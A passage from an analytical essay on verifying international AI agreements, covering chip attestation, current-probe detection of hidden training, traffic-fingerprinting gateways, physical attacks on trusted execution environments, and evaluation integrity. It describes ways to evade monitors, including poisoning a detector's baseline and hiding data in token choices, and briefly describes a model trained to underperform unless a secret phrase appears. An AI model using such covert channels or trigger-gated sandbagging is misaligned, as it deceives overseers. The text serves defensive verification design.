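Signed reports are worth collecting even from a distrusted vendor, because they make it harder for the inspected state to change its account later. Suppose China hands over its chips' reports every day, or only their hashes if the contents are secret, and two years later an engineer defects with the real training logs. China can no longer make up a new explanation for what the cluster was doing that week, because it has already committed itself to one. The Americans must have received the reports or hashes at the time, since a state that directs its vendor could otherwise produce a new set with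 old dates. China could still claim that someone had stolen the signing key. The main limit is that the record exposes nothing until contradictory evidence turns up, which may never happen.

Inspectors can also take a report from the inspected state's own vendor hardware seriously if it incriminates that state. If Huawei chips attest that they were used throughout March to train a model that China never declared, China had strong reason to suppress the report and little reason to forge it. Such a report might appear because a company acted alone or an official made a mistake. These reports will be rare because a state that can direct its vendor will usually stop them, so inspectors can conclude nothing from their absence. Inspectors also have to distinguish incriminating reports from malfunctions, since a bad signature or an outdated firmware version calls for an explanation but is not evidence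 of a secret training run.

### Evidence from outside the chip

Inspectors can check that declared work happened by re-running samples of it on hardware they trust. Undeclared work is harder to find. Baker and colleagues propose adding up the chip-hours that the declared work should have taken and comparing the total with the chip-hours available. However, AI chips can run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their maximum speed, depending on the work and how well engineers have optimised it. With that much uncertainty, inspectors might notice if a third of a data centre's chip-hours were undeclared, but they could not confirm that no more than 0.3% were.

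Electrical measurements might do better. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of an NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector was trained only on the declared work, which was answering users' requests and sitting idle. It raised an alarm at anything different, so nobody had to guess how a cheat might disguise training. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training hidden in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

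The probe belongs to the inspectors, and its result does not depend on NVIDIA's signature. This makes the experiment the most encouraging evidence so far that inspectors could detect a small amount of hidden work without the vendor's help. However, it tested only one chip and a tiny model, and no operator adjusted the disguise to fool the detector. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of investigating each alarm.

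Kimpson also found a serious weakness. The inspectors have to record the declared work on the operator's chip to train the detector on normal activity and set its alarm threshold. An operator who secretly trains a model during this recording can raise that threshold. Adding 18 windows of training, or a minute and a half, to 340 windows of declared work made the detector miss one hidden training run completely. The detector gave no sign that anything was wrong, and it still caught undisguised training when Kimpson tested it. The inspectors therefore need to know what the chip was running during the recording, and attestation from the inspected state's own vendor cannot establish that. They could make the recording on their own chips, but the recorded pattern might not match that of the operator's chip.

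Gloria Z suggests giving the chips small tasks without warning. If an operator declares that a chip's memory holds a certain model, the inspector can demand a quick calculation that uses the model's weights. A chip whose memory held something else could not return the answer in time. An operator who lied would have to keep the false declaration consistent with these answers, the power readings and the network traffic.

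Employees are another source of evidence that the vendor does not control. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They propose that companies regularly send employees to an office secured by the inspectors, where they could check their employer's declarations against what they know. Regular visits would keep a visit from identifying anyone as an informant. The state could evade this check by confining a violation to a few loyal people who know little about each other's work, and that will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

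Informants matter most for hidden sites, where there may be no chip to measure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI located facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI was looking only for large, visible facilities, so a government with spies and legal powers should find many more. But satellites can reliably spot only data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 high-end chips, and the 1% in Gloria Z's example is equivalent to 100 chips.

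Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of verification to become unworkable as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. If inspectors could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Factory tracking, too, would need inspectors or records that the vendor does not control.

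### Recording the traffic in and out

A hidden training run is of limited use if its results cannot leave the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose fingerprinting all data that enters or leaves a data centre, then requiring the operator to account for a random sample. They designed a gateway device for the cables between the data centre and the outside world.

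Each packet of data sent across the network has a header with some fields that the sender can choose freely, such as port numbers. An operator could use these fields to smuggle out a message, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers that neither side controls. To produce each random number, both sides commit to a number before seeing the other's, then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too.

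A processor that the inspectors rely on then hashes the contents of the packets and sends the inspectors only the hashes. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaving with the hashes. The inspectors use another splitter to check that the operator has not altered the hashes on the way. Neither side has to trust a processor from the other side's vendor.

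The operator stores the full data. Later, the inspectors pick a hash at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared work and checks that it produces the same traffic. The operator cannot substitute more innocent-looking data, because finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. Inspectors could guess the contents of very short records by hashing every likely word, but the device can prevent this by hashing many packets together. For a site with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the drives for a year of data would cost at most about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

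The inspectors do not need to check much of this data. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, a random check finds a true one with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *k* checks all miss the false records is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If 0.1% of the records are false, inspectors who make 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). The total number of records barely affects this probability, so the same number of checks works for a small data centre or a huge one. If false records were a tenth as common, the inspectors would need about ten times as many checks for the same chance of finding one.

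This calculation concerns the share of false records, which may be much smaller than the share of hidden work. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips serving a chatbot would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, which comes to about 400,000 terabytes over 116 days. If the operator sent out a secretly trained one-terabyte model and recorded it as ordinary customer traffic, 3,200 random checks would have less than a 1% chance of finding it. The traffic estimate is deliberately high, and if the true figure were a hundred times lower, the chance would be about 55%. Even then, inspectors would need more than 3,200 checks, or some way of aiming them at suspicious periods.

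An operator could also hide data inside the model's answers. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next word, and the choices can encode a message. Re-running the work limits this, but results differ slightly between runs, so some hidden data could go undetected. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 bits per token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They regard this as the largest remaining leak through the gateway. Making the model's calculations exactly repeatable could close it, and some developers have made progress on that.

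The gateway would also do nothing about a secret cable or radio transmitter, so inspectors would have to watch the whole building. It would not stop hidden work whose results stay inside, or whose useful result is only a few bits long, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question. It cannot show whether the declared work was permitted. Engineers have built and used most of the components, but the complete design still needs testing.

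### The case for looking inside the chip

With all these outside methods, inspectors have to infer what a chip is doing. A report from the chip could identify the code, the data and the model directly. Baker and colleagues consider this the great advantage of on-chip verification, and think it could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. This is a strong argument when the margin has to be a fraction of 1%. Kimpson's probe can distinguish training from answering requests, but Kimpson did not test whether it could tell a permitted model from a prohibited one answering similar requests.

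Moving the outside devices closer to the chips would help but would be difficult. A network tap between an AI chip and its memory would have to handle around a terabyte per second, and engineers would have to modify some of the most advanced and secret parts of the machine to install it. Taps between servers would be easier to build but would miss more.

However, Baker and colleagues warn about untrusted suppliers. With on-chip verification, the chip that does the work also reports on it. Inspectors can buy a power meter or a network tap from a supplier in their own country, but they cannot choose the inspected state's AI chips. If those chips had an irreparable flaw, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become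 widespread. Some existing chips have performance counters, but these are for debugging and are accessible through the firmware.

The supplier problem is more serious than the loss of detail. A rough measurement with a known error still limits how much a state can hide, but a precise report sets no limit if the state can have it falsified. Inspectors can still use the chip's report as a detailed declaration. An hour-by-hour account of what each chip did gives them far more to compare with the power readings, the traffic and the employees' recollections than a one-page summary would. If they could establish that the chips reported accurately, they would have good reason to rely on the reports directly, because no outside sensor is likely to provide as much detail.

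## Protecting the inspected state's model at a site abroad

When a developer sends its model abroad for testing, a close relationship between its government and its chip vendor is an advantage, because both want to keep the weights from the host. The same relationship is a concern for inspectors reading a rival's attestations, because the rival and its vendor may be working together.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that states could evaluate each other's models inside trusted execution environments. How well this protects the model depends on where the test takes place and who made the chips.

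### Where the model runs and on whose chips

Take the American developer whose model Chinese inspectors want to test. The test could happen in either country, on chips from NVIDIA or Huawei.

| Site | Chips | What keeps the weights from the Chinese government | What attestation adds to secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NVIDIA | The developer's own security | Nothing essential |
| United States | Huawei | The developer's control of the building | Nothing essential |
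| China | Huawei | Huawei's willingness to refuse its government | Protection against thieves and insiders only |
| China | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's chips and whoever guards them | Protection against everyone who cannot attack the chips physically |

At home, the developer already runs the model every day without relying on chip attestation to show that the building is secure. Huawei chips would be an odd choice there, but the inspectors might ask for them because they would trust the results more. A Huawei attestation could not rule out a hidden function that stores or transmits the weights. The developer could accept that risk because it can keep the machine off every network, shield the room against radio signals and refuse to let the chips leave afterwards.

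Testing at home is therefore safest for the developer. But a developer that controls the building can interfere with the test, so the inspectors may insist on a site of their own.

If that site uses Huawei chips, attestation still protects the weights from an employee who hopes to sell the model, a criminal gang or a competing Chinese developer. None of them can make Huawei certify a false key, but the Chinese government probably can. If it did, the American developer would receive a report that passes every check and send its decryption key to a computer belonging to Chinese intelligence. The developer might accept that risk for a model it is about to publish anyway, but not for its best unreleased one.

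NVIDIA chips remove this danger because China has no ordinary way to make NVIDIA certify a false key. Gloria Z considers it probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors from one country. That is right for the inspectors, who need evidence the United States cannot falsify. To keep its model secret, however, the developer should want only vendors from its own country, because each foreign company whose hardware handles the unencrypted weights could betray it.

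This applies to the server's main processor as well as the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which an Intel processor runs the protected virtual machine and exchanges encrypted data with the GPUs. The weights pass through that virtual machine on their way to the GPUs. If a Huawei processor replaced the Intel one, the developer would again be relying on Huawei.

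Alibaba Cloud already offers something close to this arrangement. It rents out machines that combine Intel's protected virtual machines with a GPU in confidential-computing mode, so an American customer could put a model on a Chinese company's computer and check the computer against American vendors' keys. But Alibaba Cloud owns those machines and had them in its buildings long before the customer arrived, so a developer that feared a rival government would want to bring its own.

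A site in a third country might suit both sides better, because neither rival would control the building and the host would have less reason to steal the model. The developer should still bring chips from its own country's vendors, and it would have to ask who could influence the host. The Swiss firm Crypto AG, for example, sold encryption machines to foreign governments while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. The machine would also still need a guard, because the Chinese inspectors would be in the room with it.

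### Sending the model and getting it back

The developer first buys the machines itself and records the identity and public key of every processor and GPU. Its couriers stay with the machines until technicians have installed them. The developer then accepts reports only from chips on its list. Without the list, it would have to accept any genuine chip of the same type, including one that the host had bought on the open market and spent a year taking apart.

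If someone swaps a chip in transit, its certificate will not match the list. The developer then calls off the test and loses some time and perhaps some hardware. An altered chip that still has its original key is more dangerous because its reports look right, and only the couriers protect against that.

Both sides then agree on the software and calculate its expected measurement. The developer has to check the program as carefully as the chip, since a program that sends the weights to another computer leaks them even if the hardware has no fault. Gloria Z recommends a system with only a kernel, a start-up program and the application, and no remote login.

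An unmeasured setting, such as one that switches on detailed logging, could also expose the model, even if the program's measurement was correct. The developer would get no warning of the mistake, because every later check would pass. According to Gloria Z, the security company Trail of Bits emphasised incomplete measurements as a source of weaknesses when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service.

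The machine at the site produces attestation reports, which the developer checks on its own computers at home. A large model has to be spread over several GPUs, so the links between them also need encryption, which the Blackwell system provides. If the host blocks the connection or cuts the power, the test does not happen, but the weights remain safe. The main danger is that the developer accepts firmware with a known flaw because its list of approved versions is out of date.

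Releasing the decryption key is the last step the developer can refuse, because it cannot take the key back. Before releasing it, the developer should check the report and have its guards inspect the seals and confirm that nobody has touched the machine.

When the inspectors run the agreed tests, even a perfectly isolated machine reveals something about the model through its answers, and with enough answers, someone could train an imitation. The program should limit the number of questions and return scores instead of full answers where possible. This leak is gradual, and the developer can bound it in advance by calculating how much the program will release.

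A slow connection limits what can leave if something else goes wrong. Gloria Z points out that a cable's physical capacity can support a claim that nobody used it to remove large amounts of data. For a model that takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, the minimum time is

time to send the weights = size of the weights ÷ speed of the line

This takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second and about 250 years at a kilobit per second. The slower line could still carry a page of test scores in under a minute.

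The slow line protects the model only if the encrypted weights never cross the host's network. A typical decryption key is only 256 bits long, so it could cross the line in about a quarter of a second. If the host had already copied the encrypted weights, it could then use the key to decrypt the whole model. The developer's couriers would therefore have to bring the weights into the room on drives and take the drives away afterward, and its technicians would have to check that the data had no other way out.

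When the test is over, the program erases the key and clears the memory. The couriers collect the drives, and the developer takes the machines home or destroys them. A signed report can confirm that the erasure program ran, but not that nobody copied the weights first. The developer will know if the host seizes the machines during the test, but if someone secretly copies the weights, the developer may never find out unless the stolen model turns up somewhere.

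### Protected modes on Chinese chips

A Chinese developer sending its model to the United States would want to follow the same procedure with Chinese chips. In July 2024, Huawei researchers published a design that could support this. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a protected mode for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which the company calls neural processing units (NPUs).

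The design treats the server around the NPU as hostile. The NPU starts up with measured firmware, and the model's owner and the person supplying the data each agree on a separate key with it and send their material encrypted. Before decrypting anything, the NPU blocks the server's access to the memory it will use. It then runs the model, encrypts the results and clears that memory before restoring the server's access.

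A hostile server could still try to add an extra instruction to the job, such as one that copies the weights out. In *GUARDAIN*, a later version of the design, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues explain that the NPU therefore checks the integrity of the full task list before it starts.

The researchers built the prototype on an Ascend 910A by modifying its firmware. With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, the protection slowed a model with 125 million parameters by 0.91% and one with 8 billion by 0.028%. The slowdown was larger on short inputs, reaching up to 16% for the small model, probably because setting up the protection takes a fixed amount of time, which is a larger share of a short job. *GUARDAIN* also covers training, where the protection slowed a language model with 162 million parameters by 0.16%.

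So encryption need not slow down a single accelerator much. But a 910A has only 32 gigabytes of memory, and Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that it could not load a model with 70 billion parameters. The largest model they tested had 13 billion. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how much encryption would slow down a frontier model spread over many chips.

The design also doesn't cover model theft through repeated queries or side channels, through which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as timing or power use. Dhar and colleagues dismiss physical access in an informal analysis. These choices are common in cloud security research, but they exclude the most likely attacks on a Chinese developer whose chips are in an American government building.

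The Ascend design requires trust only in the NPU, whereas NVIDIA's protected mode needs a protected virtual machine on the main processor. The Ascend design would be useful in a treaty because a Chinese developer could in principle ship accelerator cards and plug them into American servers, which would leave fewer parts to transport and guard.

Huawei has since described something similar as part of its commercial platform. Its September 2025 white paper presents an "NPU TEE" that isolates the accelerator's memory, clears it between users and issues a signed report on the NPU's identity and state (Huawei, 2025). A joint platform connects this to the protected mode of Huawei's Kunpeng processors. Another feature keeps the weights in a scrambled form that only a specified NPU can use, which reduces performance by about 5%. If it works as described, a thief could not use copies of those weights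 on another machine.

How much of this a customer can get is unclear. The white paper does not say which generations of Ascend chip have the protected mode, and it warns that the features may not be part of what a customer has bought. It describes encrypted links between machines but lists confidential computing for whole clusters as a future direction. Huawei's hardware has meanwhile grown much larger. In July 2026, the company exhibited an Ascend 950 system that links 1,024 accelerators to work like one computer, according to Yang (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场*. A model that used the full system would need protection on every accelerator and every link.

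Hygon may be the more practical choice for now. GMT8 Press' *HaiGuang Information releases the annual version of DCU software stack* (2026) reported in April that Hygon's server processors and DCU accelerators both support confidential computing. Hygon also publishes its checking code, so a Chinese developer could get the processors, accelerators and checking code from one domestic vendor.

Chinese researchers are also working on resistance to physical attack. In *SecNPU*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed an accelerator meant to protect language models from a malicious operating system and from attacks on the hardware. They evaluated its performance in a simulator, so there is no chip yet on which an American laboratory could test attacks.

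### The host has the machine

Even if NVIDIA is honest, China could open the server case and tamper with the hardware. In 2025, university researchers published three physical attacks that used cheap equipment to defeat the protected environments in widely used servers.

| Attack | Products affected | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Older servers, including those with Intel's third-generation Xeon processors | Under €50 |
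| WireTap | Servers with Intel's third-generation Xeon processors | At most about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, AMD's protected virtual machines, and NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode | Under $1,000 |

KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop the Battering RAM attack, says that the attack requires only limited physical access to a server. Intel and AMD had issued software fixes after an earlier attack by the same team, but Battering RAM showed that the underlying hardware was still vulnerable. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms which Xeon generations the newer research concerns. The affected products include the kind of machine that an American developer would send to China.

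TEE.fail takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). The attacker must also control the server's operating system, which a host already does if it runs the machine. SecurityWeek reports that the attack can expose attestation keys, which an attacker could use to run AI workloads without NVIDIA's protections while appearing to have them.

Even if NVIDIA were honest, a host with a stolen key could sign false reports just as a dishonest vendor could. The developer's list of approved chips limits the damage, since a key stolen from some other server will not match a chip on the list. The host would have to attack the machines the developer sent while it had access to them.

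These attacks fall outside what the products' makers promised to prevent. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that confidential computing has always excluded physical attacks from the threats it addresses. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that current designs gave up resistance to such attacks for speed, so their security depends on the vendor and the cloud operator working together. A commercial operator secures the building and monitors its staff on the customer's behalf, but a rival government that hosts the machine may carry out the attack itself.

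Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips were secure enough against well-resourced states. University teams have since carried out attacks that needed far less than a state's resources. A government laboratory could presumably do more, and would have no reason to publish the results. The research concerns Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, but that is no reason to think Huawei or Hygon chips are more secure. A Chinese developer should assume that an American host could attack those chips too.

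### Guards, seals and short visits

The most direct way to protect the model is never to leave the host alone with the machine. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, and list building them as an unfinished task. The developer would need its own guards in the room around the clock, with a clear view of every side of the machine. China could also post guards to make sure that the Americans do not tamper with the test. Guarding the machine does not require a new kind of chip, and Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology.

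Because the TEE.fail attack takes little time, an hourly patrol would be nearly useless, and a camera would help only if someone could respond at once. The guards would also have to know what ordinary maintenance looks like, since a repair is a good excuse for opening a case. The host government could order the guards out, so the agreement should let them shut the machine down before they leave. The developer should treat any interruption of their watch as a reason to erase everything.

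Seals are useful mainly before the developer releases the key. If a guard finds a broken seal when the machine arrives, the developer can withhold the key and lose no secrets. After the release, a broken seal shows only that the weights may have been copied. Evidence of tampering is valuable in much of arms control because inspectors can act on it later, but later action cannot undo the copying of a model.

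An enclosure that reacts to tampering would do better, because it could erase the keys or destroy the chip before an intruder reached anything. Scher and Thiergart describe such a design for a secure processor attached to an AI chip. They estimate that one version could take less than two years to design and test, and that engineers could then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues say that tamper-proof enclosures for servers still need to be developed. A developer should not replace the guards with such an enclosure until a hostile laboratory has tried hard to open one and failed.

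A short visit gives the host less time for slow laboratory work and makes constant guarding more practical. But no useful test of a frontier model would finish in three minutes. The host may also have done the slow work already, on identical chips bought elsewhere. It would then need only a brief opportunity to use what it had learned.

This also limits the value of taking the chips home or destroying them. Either step keeps the host from searching the chips for leftover data or extracting their keys for later use, but does little to hide the design of a chip that anyone can buy. The developer has more to lose with a rarer chip, because the host could study it to learn about the vendor's engineering and find weaknesses to exploit in the next test or against other customers.

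The United States has tried to keep its best AI chips from China, and Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that its export controls covered more than a dozen countries. An American developer might therefore need special permission to ship its newest machines to a Chinese site. It could send older machines instead, because testing a model takes far less computing than training it. But China could more easily obtain and study an older chip beforehand, and researchers would have had longer to publish ways to break its security.

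How much do guards help? Suppose, with invented numbers, that the host gets a few unobserved minutes on 5% of visits, and that an attack made in that time succeeds 40% of the time. The chance of losing the weights on any one visit is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. If the developer sends a valuable model abroad *n* times and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

After 20 visits, the chance of a theft is about 33%. Without guards, the host could attack on every visit, and the chance would reach 78% after only three. Attestation alone therefore offers poor protection against a capable host. Guards greatly reduce the risk, but even a small risk on each visit adds up if testing becomes routine.

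Attestation is still worth having when guards are present, because guards cannot see whether the machine loaded the agreed program or whether someone has broken in over the network. An attestation from the developer's own vendor addresses both risks, and the guards protect the hardware that produces it.

The remaining risk is harder to accept because the agreement in the example requires a test before wide release, when the weights are new and a rival would gain most from stealing them. Waiting until the weights were less valuable would defeat the purpose of the test. A developer that cannot post its own guards beside its machines should therefore keep the model in its home country and let the inspectors test it there.

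## Assuring the inspecting state that the evaluation result is true

A developer that keeps its model in its own country protects the weights but leaves foreign inspectors in a weak position to verify test results. Chinese inspectors, for example, would receive the result of a test on an American model, run in an American building on chips that an American company certified.

Moving the test to a Chinese site with NVIDIA chips and American guards would only partly help. The Chinese inspectors would control the building, but they would still depend on NVIDIA, an American vendor, for attestation of what ran on the chips.

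### Four claims behind a pass

Suppose the test has 1,000 questions about making weapons of mass destruction, and a model passes if it gives useful answers to few enough of them. A pass reassures China only if four claims are true.

| Claim | How the United States could cheat | A check that needs no attestation |
|---|---|---|
| The machine loaded the right model | Load a weaker version | Ask the public version the same questions |
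| The agreed tests ran honestly | Run a program that reports a pass whatever the model answers | Repeat some questions on hardware that China trusts |
| The questions stayed secret | Copy them and train the next model to pass | Use each question only once |
| The tested model is the deployed one | Release a stronger model afterwards | Keep testing the public service |

A single false certificate could be enough to fake the first three claims. If it certified a key held outside any chip, American officials could use that key to sign a convincing report about the declared model and the agreed test, even though no machine had run either. The inspectors would then encrypt their questions to the public key in the report, and an ordinary computer could decrypt them. To fake the fourth claim, the officials would need the machines that serve the model to customers to keep producing false reports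 for as long as the agreement lasted.

Even with an honest vendor, a hash only identifies a file, so the inspectors still have to connect the file they tested to the model that matters. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing the hash from the test with the hash on the machines that serve customers. They also suggest re-running parts of the declared training and checking that the resulting weights have the same hash.

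Keeping the test questions secret matters less if the developer commits to the model's hash before the inspectors bring them, because it can then no longer tune that model to pass. Leaked questions would help only with its next model, and fresh questions would remove that advantage. But good questions take time to write, and some are sensitive in themselves, since a precise question about a nerve agent reveals how much the Chinese chemists who wrote it know.

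Testing the public service is useful, but the inspectors would need accounts that the developer could not recognise. Otherwise, the developer could send their questions to the evaluated model and everyone else's to a stronger one. This testing also cannot cover a model that only the developer's staff or the armed forces use. Scher and Thiergart suggest using intelligence agencies to look for such models, but warn that two important uses, AI development and cyber operations, may be difficult to detect.

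A pass can also mislead when all four claims are true. A developer could train its model to answer weapons questions badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The inspectors would then test the right model honestly and still underestimate its abilities, whichever vendor made the chips. Scher and Thiergart list deliberate underperformance among the open problems in testing, and say that inspectors may need to retrain the model or examine its internal workings. A protected machine might allow this without revealing the weights, but the two sides would have to agree on much more complicated software.

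### Systems built for cooperating organisations

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that addresses all four claims, provided everyone trusts the hardware vendor. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and data. After a protected machine passes attestation, the auditor sends it the encrypted test and the developer sends it the encrypted model.

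The machine runs the test in a sandbox so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the software. It then signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, test code and data to a single result, and publishes it in a public log. When the developer later loads a model onto a protected machine that serves customers, that machine compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model, the user's question and the test result.

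Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud using Nitro Enclaves, the company's trusted execution environment. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Words or word parts per second | Cost per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected machine, no GPU | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary machine, no GPU | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without protection | 202 | $0.12 |

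The protected machine cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and would take 15 hours to produce what the GPU could produce in about eight minutes. Most of the difference arose because Nitro Enclaves could not use a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a version on GPUs with confidential computing might cost as little as five times as much as an unprotected one.

The model's weights were compressed to four bits each so that it would fit into the protected machine. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the GPU. The protocol allows this substitution because a protected machine can sign a statement that the compressed model came from the full one. That would be a loophole in a weapons test, which a model could pass because compression had damaged its knowledge. China should insist on testing the exact weights that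 customers will use.

Amazon both designed the enclave technology and ran the cloud, so the usual assurance that the hardware vendor and the operator will not collude means little here.

In their 2026 pilot, Trask and colleagues used a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. An earlier pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute had tested only GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of data. In the 2026 pilot, both sides had real secrets. Some of the questions came from the AILuminate safety benchmark's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, an organisation that audits AI systems, encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and judged them.

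The test ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU, both in protected mode. OpenMined's software was designed to run code only after both sides approved it. But each side's code may also contain secrets, so Trask and colleagues propose letting each hide parts of its code. A program checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that the developer's hidden code is not copying the questions.

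The pilot could not fully meet this standard. Google's code for running Gemini contained proprietary components, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI went ahead knowing that it could not have all the code inspected.

Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 NVIDIA article for their figure of less than 5% computing overhead and report no measurement of their own. They found that the main obstacle was the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code.

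### When the two sides are rival states

Singapore's AI safety institute took part in the same project, testing Gemini with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. The model's owner, the cloud operator and both chip vendors were American, so Singapore was relying on attestation from the inspected country's own vendors. This was reasonable, because the US government had little to gain from falsifying the result. China could not rely on the same machine for a weapons-related evaluation, because the US government would have far more to gain from falsifying that result.

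Treaty parties could fix some of the pilot's weaknesses. Google's services signed and checked the attestation report, but Chinese inspectors could run their own checking software. Outsiders could not reproduce the protected machine's operating system because building it required Google's private signing keys. If engineers separated the signature from the software that the machine measures, both governments could compile the source code and compare hashes.

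The uninspected code would be a more serious problem. It could recognise weapons questions and replace the model's answers with harmless ones. The measurement would still be correct, because the approved program included the code that did this. A rival state would have to demand all the code, or at least strict limits on the hidden parts. An American developer might refuse, since the code for running a frontier model efficiently is valuable too.

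Even if the two sides solved all these problems, China would still depend on Intel and NVIDIA to certify the hardware. The pilot also used only one GPU, while frontier models need many. Trask and colleagues name larger confidential clusters as their next step, which would make the system more useful but would not make its vendors more trustworthy to China.

### Using the inspecting state's vendor

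China could ask for the evaluation to run on Huawei chips, because the United States would struggle to make Huawei certify a false result. But the American developer would then have to put its model weights on hardware from a company that the Chinese government can probably direct.

A 2025 dispute over NVIDIA's H20, a chip the company designed to comply with American export controls, shows how a government may react to a rival's hardware. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks". *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the United States had allowed sales to resume only about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited unnamed American experts who said NVIDIA had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. It also pointed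 to calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips.

The summons was neither a penalty nor a formal security review, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Failing such a review can be very damaging, though. After the American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its chips. Ten days before the NVIDIA summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might build back doors into their products, and suggested using domestic chips in sensitive positions.

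NVIDIA told reporters that its chips had no back doors. In August it published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also argued against any law requiring such features. The company compared them to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip, and NVIDIA argued that any hidden access would eventually help hackers.

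This denial could not settle the matter, because a compromised company would have issued it too. Within days, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

None of this is good evidence that the H20 had a back door. The regulator's statement relied on unnamed experts, and China had other reasons to discourage purchases, including support for its own chip industry. But a government that does not want NVIDIA chips in its offices is unlikely to put its most valuable AI model on them for American inspectors to evaluate.

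NVIDIA has since developed software that verifies where its chips are, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (December 2025). The company planned to introduce it on Blackwell chips, which have expanded attestation features. One way to locate a chip is to measure how long a signal takes to travel there and back. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports legislation requiring location checks, says this method could place a chip within about 50 miles and use the same secure channels as NVIDIA's remote attestation. It argues that software the owner can see and control is not a back door.

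That distinction is fair, but a Chinese model owner would struggle to confirm that the channel did nothing else. Attestation requires the chip to send signed messages about itself, which a suspicious government may see as little different from surveillance. The features that make NVIDIA chips useful to American inspectors could therefore make China less willing to load a model onto them.

In November 2026, US congressman Bill Foster said NVIDIA representatives had privately told him the company could implement the tracking that his Chip Security Act would require (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm this. Its industry association had publicly called the requirement "potentially infeasible".

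American law may also limit which chips inspectors can use. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that lawmakers were close to barring sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. To test a Chinese model in China on NVIDIA's newest hardware, American inspectors might need an exemption from their own government as well as China's consent.

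### A vendor from a third country

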